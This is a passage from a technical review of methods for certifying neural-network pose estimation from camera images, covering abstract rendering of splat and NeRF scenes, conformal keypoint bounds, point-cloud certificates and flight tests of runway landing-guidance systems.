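The follow-up study also covers neural radiance fields (NeRFs), in which a neural network gives the colour and opacity at any point in space and the renderer adds up samples along a ray. Because the samples along a ray always keep the same order, a tighter calculation is possible. It starts with the farthest sample and works towards the camera, replacing the running colour p with aᵢcᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)p for each sample, where aᵢ is the sample's opacity and cᵢ its colour. In a test with five samples, this gave a range of 0.826 to 0.926, compared with 0.780 to 1.029 for the standard formula and 0.831 to 0.922 for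 random sampling.

### How tight the abstract images are

Li and colleagues tested six scenes, including a simulated airport and captures of a real garden and tree stump. The largest scenes have more than 750,000 blobs. For each pixel, the gap is the distance between its upper and lower colour bounds, with red, green and blue each on a scale from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 means the colour is known exactly, and a gap of 1.73 (the square root of 3) means the bounds allow any colour.

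The table gives selected results, assuming the scenes use metres. The sampled gap comes from random poses, so it can only underestimate the true gap.

| Scene | Camera movement | Pieces | Image size | Time | Mean gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street with trees | 2 m, one direction | 10 | 72 × 72 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Street with trees | 10 m, one direction | 200 | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
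| Lego bulldozer | 0.1 m, all directions | 20 | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Lego bulldozer | 0.3 rad, one angle | 60 | 80 × 80 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Airport | 0.5 m, all directions | 1 | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Airport | 0.001 rad, one angle | 1 | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Garden | 0.05 m, one direction | 1 | 100 × 100 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | 0.002 m, all directions | 1 | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

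The airport rotation result is the most worrying. With a 60-degree field of view, turning the camera by 0.001 radians shifts the image by less than a fifth of a pixel. But the mean gap is 20 times the sampled gap, or about 59 grey levels in each colour channel. In the Boeing runway study, Venus could not verify any image when the noise reached about a quarter of a grey level.

Using more pieces narrows the gap slowly. For the 10 m movement along the street, going from 100 pieces to 200 reduced the mean gap from 0.47 to 0.41. These figures are for the single abstract image made by combining all the pieces. A verifier can process the pieces separately, so the gap within each piece matters more, but the study doesn't report it.

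The abstract of the follow-up study reports an over-approximation error of "up to 3%" compared with sampling, but that figure seems to describe the best cases. For a NeRF of a chair, the mean gap is 0.40 with either method, but for the 2 m movement along the street, the follow-up reports the same 0.27 and 0.06 as the table.

### The speed-up over the mesh method

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, presents the only earlier method of this kind, which bounds pixel colours for scenes built from triangles. Li and colleagues converted two of the paper's scenes to Gaussian splats and report a speed-up of 2 to 14 times "while preserving precision".

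The published times give a slightly wider range of speedups, from 1.3 to about 17 times. On the street with trees, the new method took 84 to 125 seconds and the mesh method took 110 to 251. On the other scene, the new method took about 105 seconds to 2 minutes and the mesh method took 26 to 29 minutes.

The claim about precision holds only for very small camera movements. At 0.01 m, the mean gaps were similar on one scene and up to about twice as large with the new method on the other. At 0.02 m on the street scene, the mean gap was 0.24 with the new method and 0.05 with the mesh method. The largest gap at any single pixel was usually smaller with the new method. Li and colleagues suggest using the time saved to divide the movement into more pieces, but a speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times doesn't allow many more. The stronger argument for their method is that it handles rotation, which the mesh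 method does not.

### Certifying a pose estimator

The first study stops at the abstract image. Ji and colleagues pass it to a neural network and use CROWN to bound the network's output. In one test, partly funded by Boeing, they certify a pose estimator.

The estimator builds on GateNet, a network designed to find gates in drone races, which the team fine-tuned on images of an airplane and a truck. They move the virtual camera along a straight line and cut the line into pieces. A piece is certified if the position error stays below 20% for every camera position in it. They describe no keypoints, PnP step or limit on orientation error.

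| Object and scene type | Distance | Camera range | Passed sampling | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane, splats | 174.4 m | 6 m | 52.4% | 23.3% | 6.0 h |
| Truck, splats | 7.8 m | 1 m | 37.6% | 22.2% | 5.2 h |
| Airplane, NeRF | 40 m | 20 m | 46.7% | 37.2% | 1.4 h |
| Truck, NeRF | 8 m | 2 m | 75.1% | 70.0% | 0.9 h |

These percentages are shares of a continuous range of camera positions, whereas the parked-airplane studies report shares of a set of test images. The proof covers every position in a certified piece, which is an advance over proofs about single photographs. Because the images are rendered, the true pose is also known for every position, so the proof bounds the error itself.

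The verifier certifies 93% of the pieces that pass sampling for the NeRF truck, but only 44% for the splat airplane. In three of the four tests, however, the estimator itself fails on about half or more of the pieces, before the verifier adds any slack.

That is a poor result for such a loose tolerance. If the 20% refers to the distance from the object, which the study doesn't specify, the limit is 35 m for the splat airplane and about 1.6 m for the splat truck. The camera moves over a range of only 6 m for the airplane and 1 m for the truck, so a program that ignored the image and always reported the middle of the range would pass everywhere in both cases.

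Two other tests show how quickly the computation grows. For image classification, the team moved the camera in a full circle around each object. For the splat airplane, they divided the circle into 62,832 pieces of 0.0001 radians each, or 4 mm of travel at a distance of 40 m. They certified 74.5% of the pieces in 19 hours, while 96.0% passed sampling. For object detection, they certified between 42.4% and 80.4% of the pieces, but this test requires only a confident detection and doesn't check the box's position.

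The classification test took about one second per piece, for a single circle at one height and distance. At that speed, covering all six pose numbers would take about 12 days if each number's range were split into 10 pieces, and about 30,000 years if each were split into 100.

Another difficulty in applying abstract images to a keypoint detector would be that the correct keypoint locations move with the camera, so the acceptable heatmap cells depend on the pose. The simplest solution is to use pieces so short that no true keypoint moves more than a fraction of a cell. The joint check from the second airplane study could then run on each piece, with a slightly stricter tolerance to allow for that movement.

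### Regions where the image doesn't change

Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, use the fact that a digital image has a finite number of pixels, so the image may not change if the camera moves a very small distance. They call a set of positions that produce identical images an image-invariant region.

Their scenes consist of triangles, and in their camera model the image depends only on which pixel each corner falls in. For a camera with a focal length of f pixels that looks straight ahead, a corner at sideways position x and depth Z stays in pixel n as long as

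nZ ≤ f(x − x_c) < (n + 1)Z

where x_c is the camera's sideways position. Z depends linearly on how far forward the camera is, so each corner gives linear inequalities, and all of them together describe a region with flat sides. The software runs the network once per region, on an ordinary image. The result is exact for every position in that region, and the network can be of any type.

The problem is the number of regions. With a focal length of 250 pixels, a corner 100 m away changes pixel at most once for every 0.4 m the camera moves sideways. But if a scene has 100 such corners at random places within their pixels, the first of them crosses into another pixel after about 4 mm.

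The team tested a simulated drone that follows a road between obstacles. Its camera takes 49 × 49 pixel images and always faces the same way, and its network chooses between turning left, going straight and turning right. The team tried to prove that every flight starting in a cube of about 1 cm³ covers 9.5 m without a collision. The basic method proved 2 of 18 cases safe, found collisions in 7 and ran out of time after 30 minutes in the other 9. A second version, which groups regions where the drone gives the same command, proved all 9 of the timed-out cases safe in 4 to 40 minutes each, although the team had to shrink the starting region to a quarter of its size in the most complex scene.

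The same idea could certify a pose estimator without over-approximating the network. The estimator returns one pose for the whole region, so its worst error is the distance from that pose to the farthest point of the region. With a real camera, however, sensor noise makes even two photographs from the same position differ. An edge that moves partway across a pixel also changes that pixel's brightness, an effect the camera model leaves out.

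### Smoothing over pixel noise

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, certify image classifiers by changing the classifier. Their smoothed version adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times and averages the results. This average can't change abruptly. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most likely classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the top class stays the same for every image within a distance of

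(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences.

To cover a camera movement, the method renders images at closely spaced positions along it. The positions must be close enough that, in any image between two neighbours, every pixel has its value from one of the two end images. Let d be the distance between those end images. The squared distances from any image in between to the two ends add up to d², so that image is within d/√2 of at least one end. The proof therefore succeeds if d/√2 is below the limit for every pair of neighbours.

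For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit is 0.64, so d² must be less than about 0.82. In a greyscale image, a pixel that changes from asphalt at 0.2 to white paint at 0.9 adds 0.49 to d². Only one such pixel may change between neighbouring positions, so a detailed image needs a great many positions.

Hu and colleagues report about 80% certified accuracy relative to an earlier method that adds random camera movements instead of pixel noise, and their method uses only 30% as many rendered images. It works with large networks because it never analyses their layers. However, the published proof covers movement along or around one axis at a time, and the method needs a dense coloured 3D model of the scene or at least one frame of depth data. It certifies a class label and gives no bound in metres.

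The probabilities p_A and p_B come from sampling, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* describes this risk as unacceptable for safety-critical uses and proposes a deterministic version that bounds the pixel values with linear functions.

### Lenses, shutters, light and weather

All of these methods use an idealised camera. The table summarises how they and the methods in earlier sections treat the main physical effects.

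| Effect | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Lens distortion | Assumed to be absent or already corrected |
| Motion blur | Proposed as a blend with blurred copies, but not tested |
| Rolling shutter | Ignored, since every method assigns one pose to the whole image |
| Exposure | Bounded as a change in brightness or contrast, with a fixed camera |
| Weather | Proposed as a blend with altered copies, or left to a learned image generator |
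| Errors in the scene model | Bounded for a few chosen changes, otherwise assumed to be zero |

Lens distortion should be fairly easy to add. The usual correction is a smooth formula for how far each point shifts, and linear functions can bound it just as they bound the division by depth. GateNet would be a good test, because its designers built it for a fish-eye camera, while Ji and colleagues certify their version with a pinhole model.

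Abstract images can already cover motion blur and rolling shutter if the camera stays within the pose range while it captures the image. With motion blur, a pixel averages the light it receives as the camera moves. Every value in that average lies between the pixel's bounds, so the average does too. With a rolling shutter, the sensor reads the rows one after another, so each row shows the scene from a slightly different pose, but each pixel still stays within its bounds. This works because the bounds treat every pixel separately, a property that Ji and colleagues list as a limitation.

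However, the pose range would have to be much larger than those in their classification test. A drone flying past at 10 m/s moves 1 cm during a 1 ms exposure and 20 cm in the 20 ms a sensor takes to read its rows, whereas the pieces around the airplane are only 4 mm long.

A change in exposure adds one unknown, a factor that multiplies every pixel, and a ReLU can represent the clipping of bright pixels at pure white. *General Lipschitz* (2023) gives smoothing certificates for classifiers under brightness shifts and combinations of such changes. None of the studies described here certifies a pose estimator under a change of exposure and a camera movement together, though a camera with automatic exposure produces both whenever it turns towards the sun.

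Weather is harder because most of it has no simple formula, though fog does. A standard model replaces a pixel's colour c with c·e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd)), where d is the depth, A is the fog's colour and β is its density. The abstract renderer already bounds depths and exponentials, so β could become a seventh unknown. Raindrops on the lens, wet reflections and snow on a runway would need a different method. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) represents changes in the environment with a learned image generator. Its proofs can cover complicated variation, but they apply only to images the generator can produce.

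### When the scene itself is wrong

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the reconstructed scene accurately represents reality. They also publish figures for how far the reconstructions are from their reference images. Converted to grey levels, these figures correspond to a typical (root-mean-square) error per pixel of about 10 for the splat airplane, 15 for the splat truck, 17 for the NeRF truck, 18 for the NeRF airplane and 29 for the splat airport.

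A certificate for the rendered airplane therefore doesn't carry over to photographs of it. One could add the reconstruction error to the abstract image as extra noise, but an error of 10 grey levels is about 40 times the noise at which Venus verified nothing on Boeing's network. Reconstruction errors are probably also concentrated around edges and fine detail, which a keypoint detector depends on.

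A more promising option is to let the scene vary along with the camera. Li and colleagues bounded the images of the street while two trees changed colour, moved by up to 1 m or became more opaque. If someone measured the range of error in the blobs' positions and colours, the renderer could apply those ranges to the whole scene. However, the bounds would widen. In the follow-up study, allowing the trees' positions to vary by 0.1 gave a mean gap of 0.27, compared with 0.11 from sampling. Varying the positions and colours of existing blobs also wouldn't account for an object that arrived after the scene was captured, such as a fuel truck.

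Habeeb and colleagues cite some evidence on how well conclusions from simulated scenes transfer to real ones. Fremont and others repeated simulated driving tests on a real track and found that 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, while 62.5% of the unsafe ones were unsafe there too. These results are encouraging for testing, but a proof about a simulated scene would need a failure rate far below the 6.7% seen here to count as a guarantee about the real one.

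## Conformal keypoints: statistical guarantees on an object's pose

Every worst-case proof in the earlier sections depends on a mathematical description of the images a camera can produce. In *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, Yang and Pavone (2023) instead measure a keypoint detector's errors on 200 labelled photographs and use the results to draw a region around each keypoint in a new photograph. The regions contain all the true keypoints with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. They then use geometry to convert the regions into a set of poses that contains the true pose with the same probability.

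The method uses a heatmap network to find the keypoints in an ordinary colour image. Luo and Liu mistakenly describe it as a method for point clouds, which are sets of 3D points measured by a depth sensor.

### From nine scores to a region

The statistical technique is called conformal prediction. It starts with a score for how badly the detector did on a labelled image. Let yₖ be the true location of keypoint k, qₖ the peak of its heatmap and pₖ the probability at that peak, after scaling the heatmap to add up to 1. The image's score is

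s = the largest value of pₖ ‖yₖ − qₖ‖ over all keypoints k

An error of a given size scores higher when the detection is more confident. For example, an error of 3 pixels scores 1.5 if the peak has a probability of 0.5, but only 0.6 if the probability is 0.2.

Suppose nine labelled images, the calibration set, have these scores:

0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 1.8, 4.0

If a tenth image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 1.8 only if it ranks first or second, which has a probability of 20%. An image's score is that of its worst keypoint, so there is an 80% probability that all the true keypoints in the new image lie within 1.8/pₖ pixels of their detected locations. This radius is 3.6 pixels when the peak probability pₖ is 0.5, and 9 pixels when it is 0.2.

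In general, with n calibration images and a permitted failure rate ε, the threshold is the kth largest score, where k is (n + 1)ε rounded down. For 90% coverage in the example, the threshold is the largest score, 4.0, and the circles more than double in radius.

One bad calibration image can therefore enlarge every region. A common remedy in computer vision is to pass each error through a function that grows more slowly for large errors. Yang and Pavone prove that this has no effect here if the function is always increasing. The order of the images by error stays the same, so the same image sets the threshold and the regions do not change.

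They also test a version with ellipses, computed from the 100 most likely cells of each heatmap. If a heatmap is spread out in one direction, so is its ellipse.

### From regions to a set of poses

Measure image positions from the centre of the image. A keypoint with camera coordinates (X, Y, Z) then lands at (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the focal length in pixels. If its region is a circle with centre (a, b) and radius r, the pose has to satisfy

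(fX/Z − a)² + (fY/Z − b)² ≤ r²

Multiplying by Z² removes the division:

(fX − aZ)² + (fY − bZ)² ≤ r²Z²,  with Z > 0

X, Y and Z depend linearly on the rotation matrix and the translation, so each keypoint gives one quadratic inequality in those 12 numbers. The pose uncertainty set contains every pose that satisfies all these inequalities. The true pose is in this set exactly when all the true keypoints are in their regions, so the set has the same coverage as the keypoint regions.

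Unlike the parked-airplane studies, this method needs no linear approximation of PnP. For example, suppose the camera sees the 20 m marking from the first section squarely from 100 m. If the region for each end extends 3 pixels either way, the marking's true length in the image is between 44 and 56 pixels, so its distance is between 89 and 114 m.

Sometimes no pose fits all the regions, so the set is empty. If the camera and object models are right, at least one region must not contain its keypoint. A robot could treat an empty set as a warning, much like an alert from the outlier monitor in a runway landing system.

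### An average pose and its largest possible error

A controller usually needs a single pose and a limit on its error. To get the pose, Yang and Pavone pick three keypoints at random, pick a random point in each keypoint's region and solve for the poses that fit. They keep the poses that lie in the pose uncertainty set and average their rotations and translations. A thousand attempts typically give about 100 such poses. If there are none, they average 50 unchecked poses.

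To compute a limit on the error, they look for the pose in the set farthest from the average, once for rotation and once for translation. The set isn't convex, so an ordinary search might stop at a local maximum and understate the error. They therefore use a semidefinite relaxation, the technique that Chen and colleagues applied to PnP. The relaxed problem allows every pose in the set and possibly more, so even when the relaxation isn't exact, the answer can be too large but, apart from the solver's numerical error, can't be too small.

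The simplest relaxation uses products of two pose numbers at a time. It takes about 0.1 seconds, but at 90% coverage its rotation limit was never below 100°. The next one uses products of up to four and takes about 8 seconds. According to Yang and Pavone, it came within 0.1% of the exact answer for rotation in 99% of 8,784 test problems.

### Tests on tabletop objects

The test images come from LineMOD Occlusion (LM-O), a dataset of 1,214 photographs of eight objects on a table. Yang and Pavone calibrated on 200 of them. The set contained the true pose about 90% of the time for a target of 90%, and about 60% for a target of 60%. The rates for individual objects were generally within 5 percentage points of the target.

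They tested on all 1,214 images, including the 200 used for calibration. This slightly inflates the reported coverage, because the threshold covers about 90% of the calibration images by construction. If coverage on the other 1,014 images were 85%, the reported coverage would be about 86%.

Yang and Pavone plot the error limits without giving averages, and call them reasonably tight for most images. But some rotation limits reach 180°, so the object could be facing any way. They trace the problem to an egg box. One of the detector's developers told them that annotators may have labelled it inconsistently because they considered it symmetric. To cover those labels, the egg box's regions had to be about ten times as large as those of the other objects.

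Yang and Pavone count this as an advantage, because the user can see that the uncertainty is large. It also shows that the guarantee is about agreement with the labels. If annotators had placed one keypoint 5 pixels too far left in every image and the detector had learned to do the same, the regions would be small but in the wrong place.

The average pose is about as accurate as the poses other methods estimate. With bounding boxes from an object detector, its average keypoint error was below 5 pixels in 57% to 62% of cases, compared with 61% for PVNet, an established pose estimator. With the true bounding boxes, which a robot wouldn't have, the share rose to between 67% and 71%.

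### What 90% coverage promises

The guarantee holds on average over images, so coverage in fog can be far below 90%. When the true pose is outside the set, the error limits are not valid, and the user usually can't tell.

The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. Yang and Pavone give the distribution of coverage for a single set. With 200 images, long-run coverage is usually between about 86% and 94%. With the nine images in the example and a target of 80%, there is a 7% chance that long-run coverage is below 60%.

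The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have appeared in any order. Frames from a single video usually fail this condition because neighbouring frames look alike. Yang and Pavone argue that LM-O meets it because the photographers divided the hemisphere above the objects into equal pieces and took at most one picture from each. But exchangeability also depends on how the calibration images were chosen. A random choice would make them exchangeable with the rest of the dataset however the camera had moved. The organisers of BOP, a benchmark for pose estimation, chose the 200 calibration images, and Yang and Pavone don't say how. Even if the images are exchangeable, the guarantee covers only more photographs of this table, and a different room would need its own calibration.

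An attacker breaks exchangeability by choosing images deliberately. The circles then offer little protection, because their radius shrinks as the peak probability rises. If an altered image makes the network assign a high probability to the wrong location, the circle will be small and in the wrong place.

Worst-case proofs make no assumptions about the data distribution and cover adversarial attacks, but only within a specified perturbation set. Conformal prediction doesn't require such a set, and it can cover fog, shadows and new viewpoints if the calibration images include them in realistic proportions. Network size hardly matters because the method uses only the network's outputs.

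Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes at least 999 calibration images, and one in a million takes at least 999,999. With these minimum numbers, the threshold is the worst score in the calibration set, so a single badly labelled image could make every region too large to be useful.

### Ellipsoids in place of spheres

A limit on translation error describes a sphere around the estimated position, but the uncertainty is larger in some directions than in others. For the marking at 100 m, one pixel of error changes the estimated distance five times as much as it changes the sideways position. A sphere large enough for the distance error is five times too wide in both sideways directions, so its volume is 25 times too large.

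Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, compute an ellipsoid instead. Their method, SLUE, uses a result called the S-lemma to search for the smallest ellipsoid around the estimated pose that contains the whole pose uncertainty set.

Suppose x is known to lie between 1 and 3, and the estimate is 1.5. The first fact is the same as x² − 4x + 3 ≤ 0. The claim that x is within 1.5 of the estimate is the same as x² − 3x ≤ 0. To prove it, find a positive multiple of the first expression that is never smaller than the second. A multiple of 1.5 works:

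x² − 3x − 1.5(x² − 4x + 3) = −0.5(x − 3)² ≤ 0  for every x

Whenever the first expression is zero or negative, the second must be too. SLUE does the same with one multiplier for each condition on the pose and chooses the multipliers and the ellipsoid together. With several conditions, the ellipsoid may be larger than necessary. Letting the multipliers vary with the pose gives a tighter ellipsoid but takes longer to compute.

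On LM-O, the simple version of SLUE took 39 milliseconds per image and the tighter version took 548. Yang and Pavone's bounds took 238 and 3,671 milliseconds in the team's implementation. SLUE's translation bounds were several orders of magnitude smaller in volume, and the tighter version's rotation bounds were about as good as Yang and Pavone's. The simple version's bounds can still be very loose. In one example, its ellipsoid stretched along the line of sight as far as the camera.

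For the tighter version, the median translation volume on LM-O is equal to a sphere with a radius of about 4 cm. The median rotation volume corresponds to about 23° in every direction, although another table in the paper lists a volume ten times as large, which would mean 49°. A position uncertainty of 4 cm might be workable for a robot hand, but a rotation uncertainty of 23° is large.

The coverage behind these figures is lower than it looks, because Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrate each keypoint separately. If each of ten keypoints has a 10% chance of being outside its region, the chance that all ten are inside is 35% if the errors are independent, and could in theory be zero if they are not. The table shows the coverage they measured for a target of 90% per keypoint. YCB-V is another set of household objects, and CAST is a drone video of a remote-controlled car.

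| Dataset | Calibration images | Keypoints in their regions | True pose in the uncertainty set | True pose in the simple ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-O | 200 real | 90.7% | 68.5% | 91.1% |
| YCB-V | 2,000 synthetic | 93.0% | 72.9% | 90.9% |
| CAST | 200 from the same video | 90.9% | 56.5% | 86.5% |

Coverage returns to about 90% with the simple ellipsoid only because that ellipsoid is loose, which the team calls a coincidence. They don't report coverage for the tighter ellipsoids, but it could be as low as 68.5% on LM-O.

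Yang and Pavone guarantee the same probability for the pose as for the keypoints. This guarantee is valid because they score each image by its worst keypoint, although Shaikewitz and colleagues present the loss of coverage as a correction to it. SLUE could use the same score without changing the ellipsoid calculation, but both the regions and the ellipsoids would be larger.

On YCB-V, where the calibration images differed from the test images, coverage missed its target. It was only 47.4% with a target of 60% per keypoint, and slightly too high with a target of 90%. Errors in the dataset's labels may explain part of this. SLUE doesn't correct for differences between calibration and test images, so a user who calibrates on synthetic images can't rely on the stated percentage.

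Assuming that the errors are Gaussian is no safer. The team also tested a standard Gaussian model, and its 90% ellipsoid contained the true pose in 93% of the LM-O cases but only 21% of the CAST frames.

### Checking each pose against a point cloud

If the robot also has a depth sensor, it can test each estimated pose by placing a 3D model of the object at that pose and comparing the model with the measured points. *Certifiable Object Pose Estimation* (Talak, Peng and Carlone, 2022) works out when such a test proves that the pose is right. Its method is the one in this group that works from point clouds, and it uses no colour image.

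The true pose is one of the poses that could have produced the measured points. If the estimate is also one of them, and they are all close together, the estimate must be close to the true pose. Talak and colleagues call the checks for these two conditions certificates.

The certificate of observable correctness checks that the estimate fits the data. Every measured point must lie within a set distance of the model's surface. Not every point on the model's surface needs a measured point nearby, because the sensor sees only part of the object.

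The certificate of non-degeneracy checks whether the data are enough to determine the pose. If a mug's handle is hidden, the mug can turn about its axis and still fit the points perfectly. An engineer therefore lists groups of keypoints that would determine the pose if visible, such as a few on the handle. The check passes if every keypoint in at least one group has a measured point nearby.

If both checks pass, the theorem limits the gap between the model's surface at the estimated pose and its surface at the true pose. For example, if the sensor noise is at most 2 mm and the first check allows 5 mm, no point on either surface is more than about 7 mm from the other. Turning a perfectly symmetric object about its axis doesn't count as an error under this measure.

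The theorem also assumes that the listed groups determine the pose, with some room for error. If the second check allows 5 mm, a group must still determine the pose when its keypoints are up to 14 mm from the nearest visible point. Talak and colleagues say this is hard to prove, so they choose the groups by hand and test them. The guarantee for a real object therefore depends on how well they choose.

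They built the certificates into an estimator called C-3PO, which detects keypoints in the point cloud and then adjusts them until the model fits. The table gives results for three objects whose pose is often ambiguous. "Correct" means the average distance between the surfaces is below 5% of the object's diameter for the cap and mug, and below 2 cm for the cracker box.

| Object | Correct, all poses | Correct, first check passed | Correct, both passed | Share of poses that passed both |
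|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 78% | 78% | 100% | 32% |
| Mug | 68% | 83% | 100% | 22% |
| Cracker box | 68% | 69% | 100% | 42% |

The first check alone removes few of the errors, because a wrong pose can fit an ambiguous point cloud as well as the right one. With both checks, every accepted pose was correct. Judging from the percentages, there were 50 test cases per object, which would make 48 accepted poses in all. With no errors among 48, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. The test is also less strict than the theorem, because it limits only the average distance between the surfaces, while the theorem limits the largest.

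The checks are conservative. About 107 of the 150 poses were correct, and the checks rejected more than half of those 107. This may be acceptable for a robot that can move and look again.

These certificates apply to each measurement separately and need no calibration set or perturbation set, but they hold only if the noise stays within the limit. A single stray point usually causes a rejection, which is safe. A sensor that reads every distance 3 cm too long is more dangerous, because a pose that is 3 cm too far away then fits the points and can pass both checks.

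A follow-up, *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators via Ensemble Self-Training* (2023), also compares the estimated pose with the object's outline in the image. It leaves out the non-degeneracy check, so it offers no formal guarantee.

For cameras, Ladner and colleagues' certified pose set could provide the missing check. It encloses every pose that could have produced the image, within the assumed noise. If no two positions in that set are more than 2 m apart, any estimate inside it has a position error of at most 2 m, even if an unverified network produced it.

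## Runway landing systems and aviation approval

Developers of runway landing systems rely mainly on test data, statistics and in-flight monitoring of the neural network. Daedalean, a company in Zurich, flew a prototype built on these methods in 2021. In August 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Airbus company A³ published a runway-corner detector that predicts the size of its own errors. A formal proof could fill some gaps in both systems, but it would not have prevented most of the problems Daedalean had in flight.

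### Daedalean's landing guidance

Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues studied the prototype for a year with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and describe it in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021). The prototype guides small aircraft towards a paved runway in daylight and good visibility, from 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) to 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m) before the runway.

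A 12-megapixel camera takes six images a second. One network finds the runways in each image, and conventional software tracks them from frame to frame. Once the pilot or the flight plan has selected a runway, the software crops a region three times the size of the runway's bounding box, resizes it to 128 × 128 pixels and passes it to another network, the runway extractor.

The extractor estimates the runway's outline rather than keypoints. It describes the outline with six numbers: the two coordinates of its vanishing point, three angles, and the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the near end. Balduzzi and colleagues decided against using only the corners because trees can hide them and a small error in one corner can greatly change the estimated height. A formula computes a pose from the six numbers and the runway's width, which comes from a database. A Kalman filter then smooths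 the result by combining successive poses with a model of the aircraft's descent.

The extractor consists of four copies of the same network, each with about 2.25 million parameters and trained from different random starting weights. Each copy estimates the six numbers and its own likely error. Differences between the copies' estimates add to the reported uncertainty.

### A statistical safety argument

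The safety argument rests on learning assurance, a development process that Daedalean worked out with EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. It covers the choice of data, training, testing and installation on the aircraft. Its aim is a guarantee of the form

P(E_new − E_dev < ε) > 1 − δ

where E_dev is the network's average error on the development data and E_new is its average error on new images. With high probability, then, the network does at most slightly worse in use than in development.

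For a finished network with errors on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard bound is ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of independent test images. With 2,000 images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is about 0.027. If those images were frames from 20 landings, and the error hardly changed within a landing, n would be closer to 20 and ε about 0.27.

This guarantee limits only the average error, so a network could be badly wrong on one image in a hundred and still satisfy it. Like conformal prediction, it assumes that the data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

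Daedalean had more than 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports. Because the system was still in development, it used validation images instead of collecting a separate test set for this project. On runways excluded from training, the errors were larger and the typical error was no longer close to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the runways it was trained on.

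The predicted uncertainties also seem to have failed on the excluded runways. A well-calibrated Gaussian estimate puts 68% of errors within one standard deviation. Assuming Daedalean's published figures use that measure, the share was 73% to 88% for real images held out at random from the training data. On excluded runways, it fell to 22% for one of the angles and 23% for the vanishing point's vertical position. The share for the vertical position was also only 23% on held-out landings at Brno, where the team had collected training data. The network therefore greatly underestimated its errors on unfamiliar runways, where a warning would have been most useful, and sometimes on a familiar one.

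To see which parts of an image the extractor relies on, the team moved a blurred 8 × 8 pixel square across the image and recorded how the pose changed. Blurring the runway's corners and edges or the horizon changed the pose most. A verifier could extend each test to every partial blur, because the blends of the original and blurred images form a line segment, the easiest kind of perturbation set to verify in the parked-airplane studies.

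Monitors are supposed to catch images outside the system's operating conditions. They check the aircraft's rough position, the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness, and whether the predicted uncertainty is unusually high. The team switched this detection off for the flight tests because it wasn't finished.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carried the system on two flights with 18 approaches, plus a final landing on each flight. On the first approach, the system engaged at 1.9 nautical miles and mostly stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track. For the glide slope, 0.3° is about 15 m of height at 1 nautical mile from the runway, because Daedalean measures the angle from a point 1 km beyond the near end. The team assumed the GPS track was uncertain by 10 m, so the comparison can't reveal errors much smaller than that.

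Balduzzi and colleagues say the system performed well and the failures were well understood. The table lists the main problems.

| Problem | Cause |
|---|---|
| The system lost the runway for a few seconds in sharp turns | The onboard computer could run the runway detector only every 1.4 seconds |
| No guidance on two of four approaches to an unfamiliar runway | A parallel runway came into view first |
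| The system briefly tracked a river with two bridges | The detector mistook it for a runway |
| Distance and height estimates slightly too low | The database had the wrong runway width |
| No detection in the evening, though the pilots could see the runway | Low light, with camera images darker than the pilots' view |

A proof that small image changes can't alter the extractor's output would not have prevented any of these. Most of them arose before an image reached the extractor. The wrong runway width entered afterwards, and it is particularly hard to notice because the resulting pose is consistent but wrongly scaled. If the database listed a 32 m wide runway as 31 m, every distance would come out about 3% short, or 58 m at 1 nautical mile. The glide slope angle would change much less because height and distance shrink together.

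Flight tests alone can't establish a low failure rate. Eighteen approaches without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 15%. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about 3 million independent approaches without a failure.

### Runway corners with predicted uncertainty

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) again uses keypoints. A network finds the four corners of the runway in a 224 × 224 pixel crop, and PnP computes the pose from them. Romeo Valentin also co-wrote the earlier Daedalean study.

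The network produces a small heatmap for each corner and reads it with a soft-argmax, the average of the cell positions weighted by a softmax of their scores. In one dimension, with scores h₀ to h₆ for seven columns, the position is

x = Σⱼ Pⱼ · j/6,  with Pⱼ = exp(hⱼ) / (exp(h₀) + … + exp(h₆))

Suppose column 3 has a probability of 0.7 and column 4 has 0.3. The average is column 3.3, or pixel 123.2 in a crop 224 pixels wide. If the probabilities change to 0.69 and 0.31, the predicted corner moves by 0.37 pixels, so its position isn't limited to whole cells of the coarse grid.

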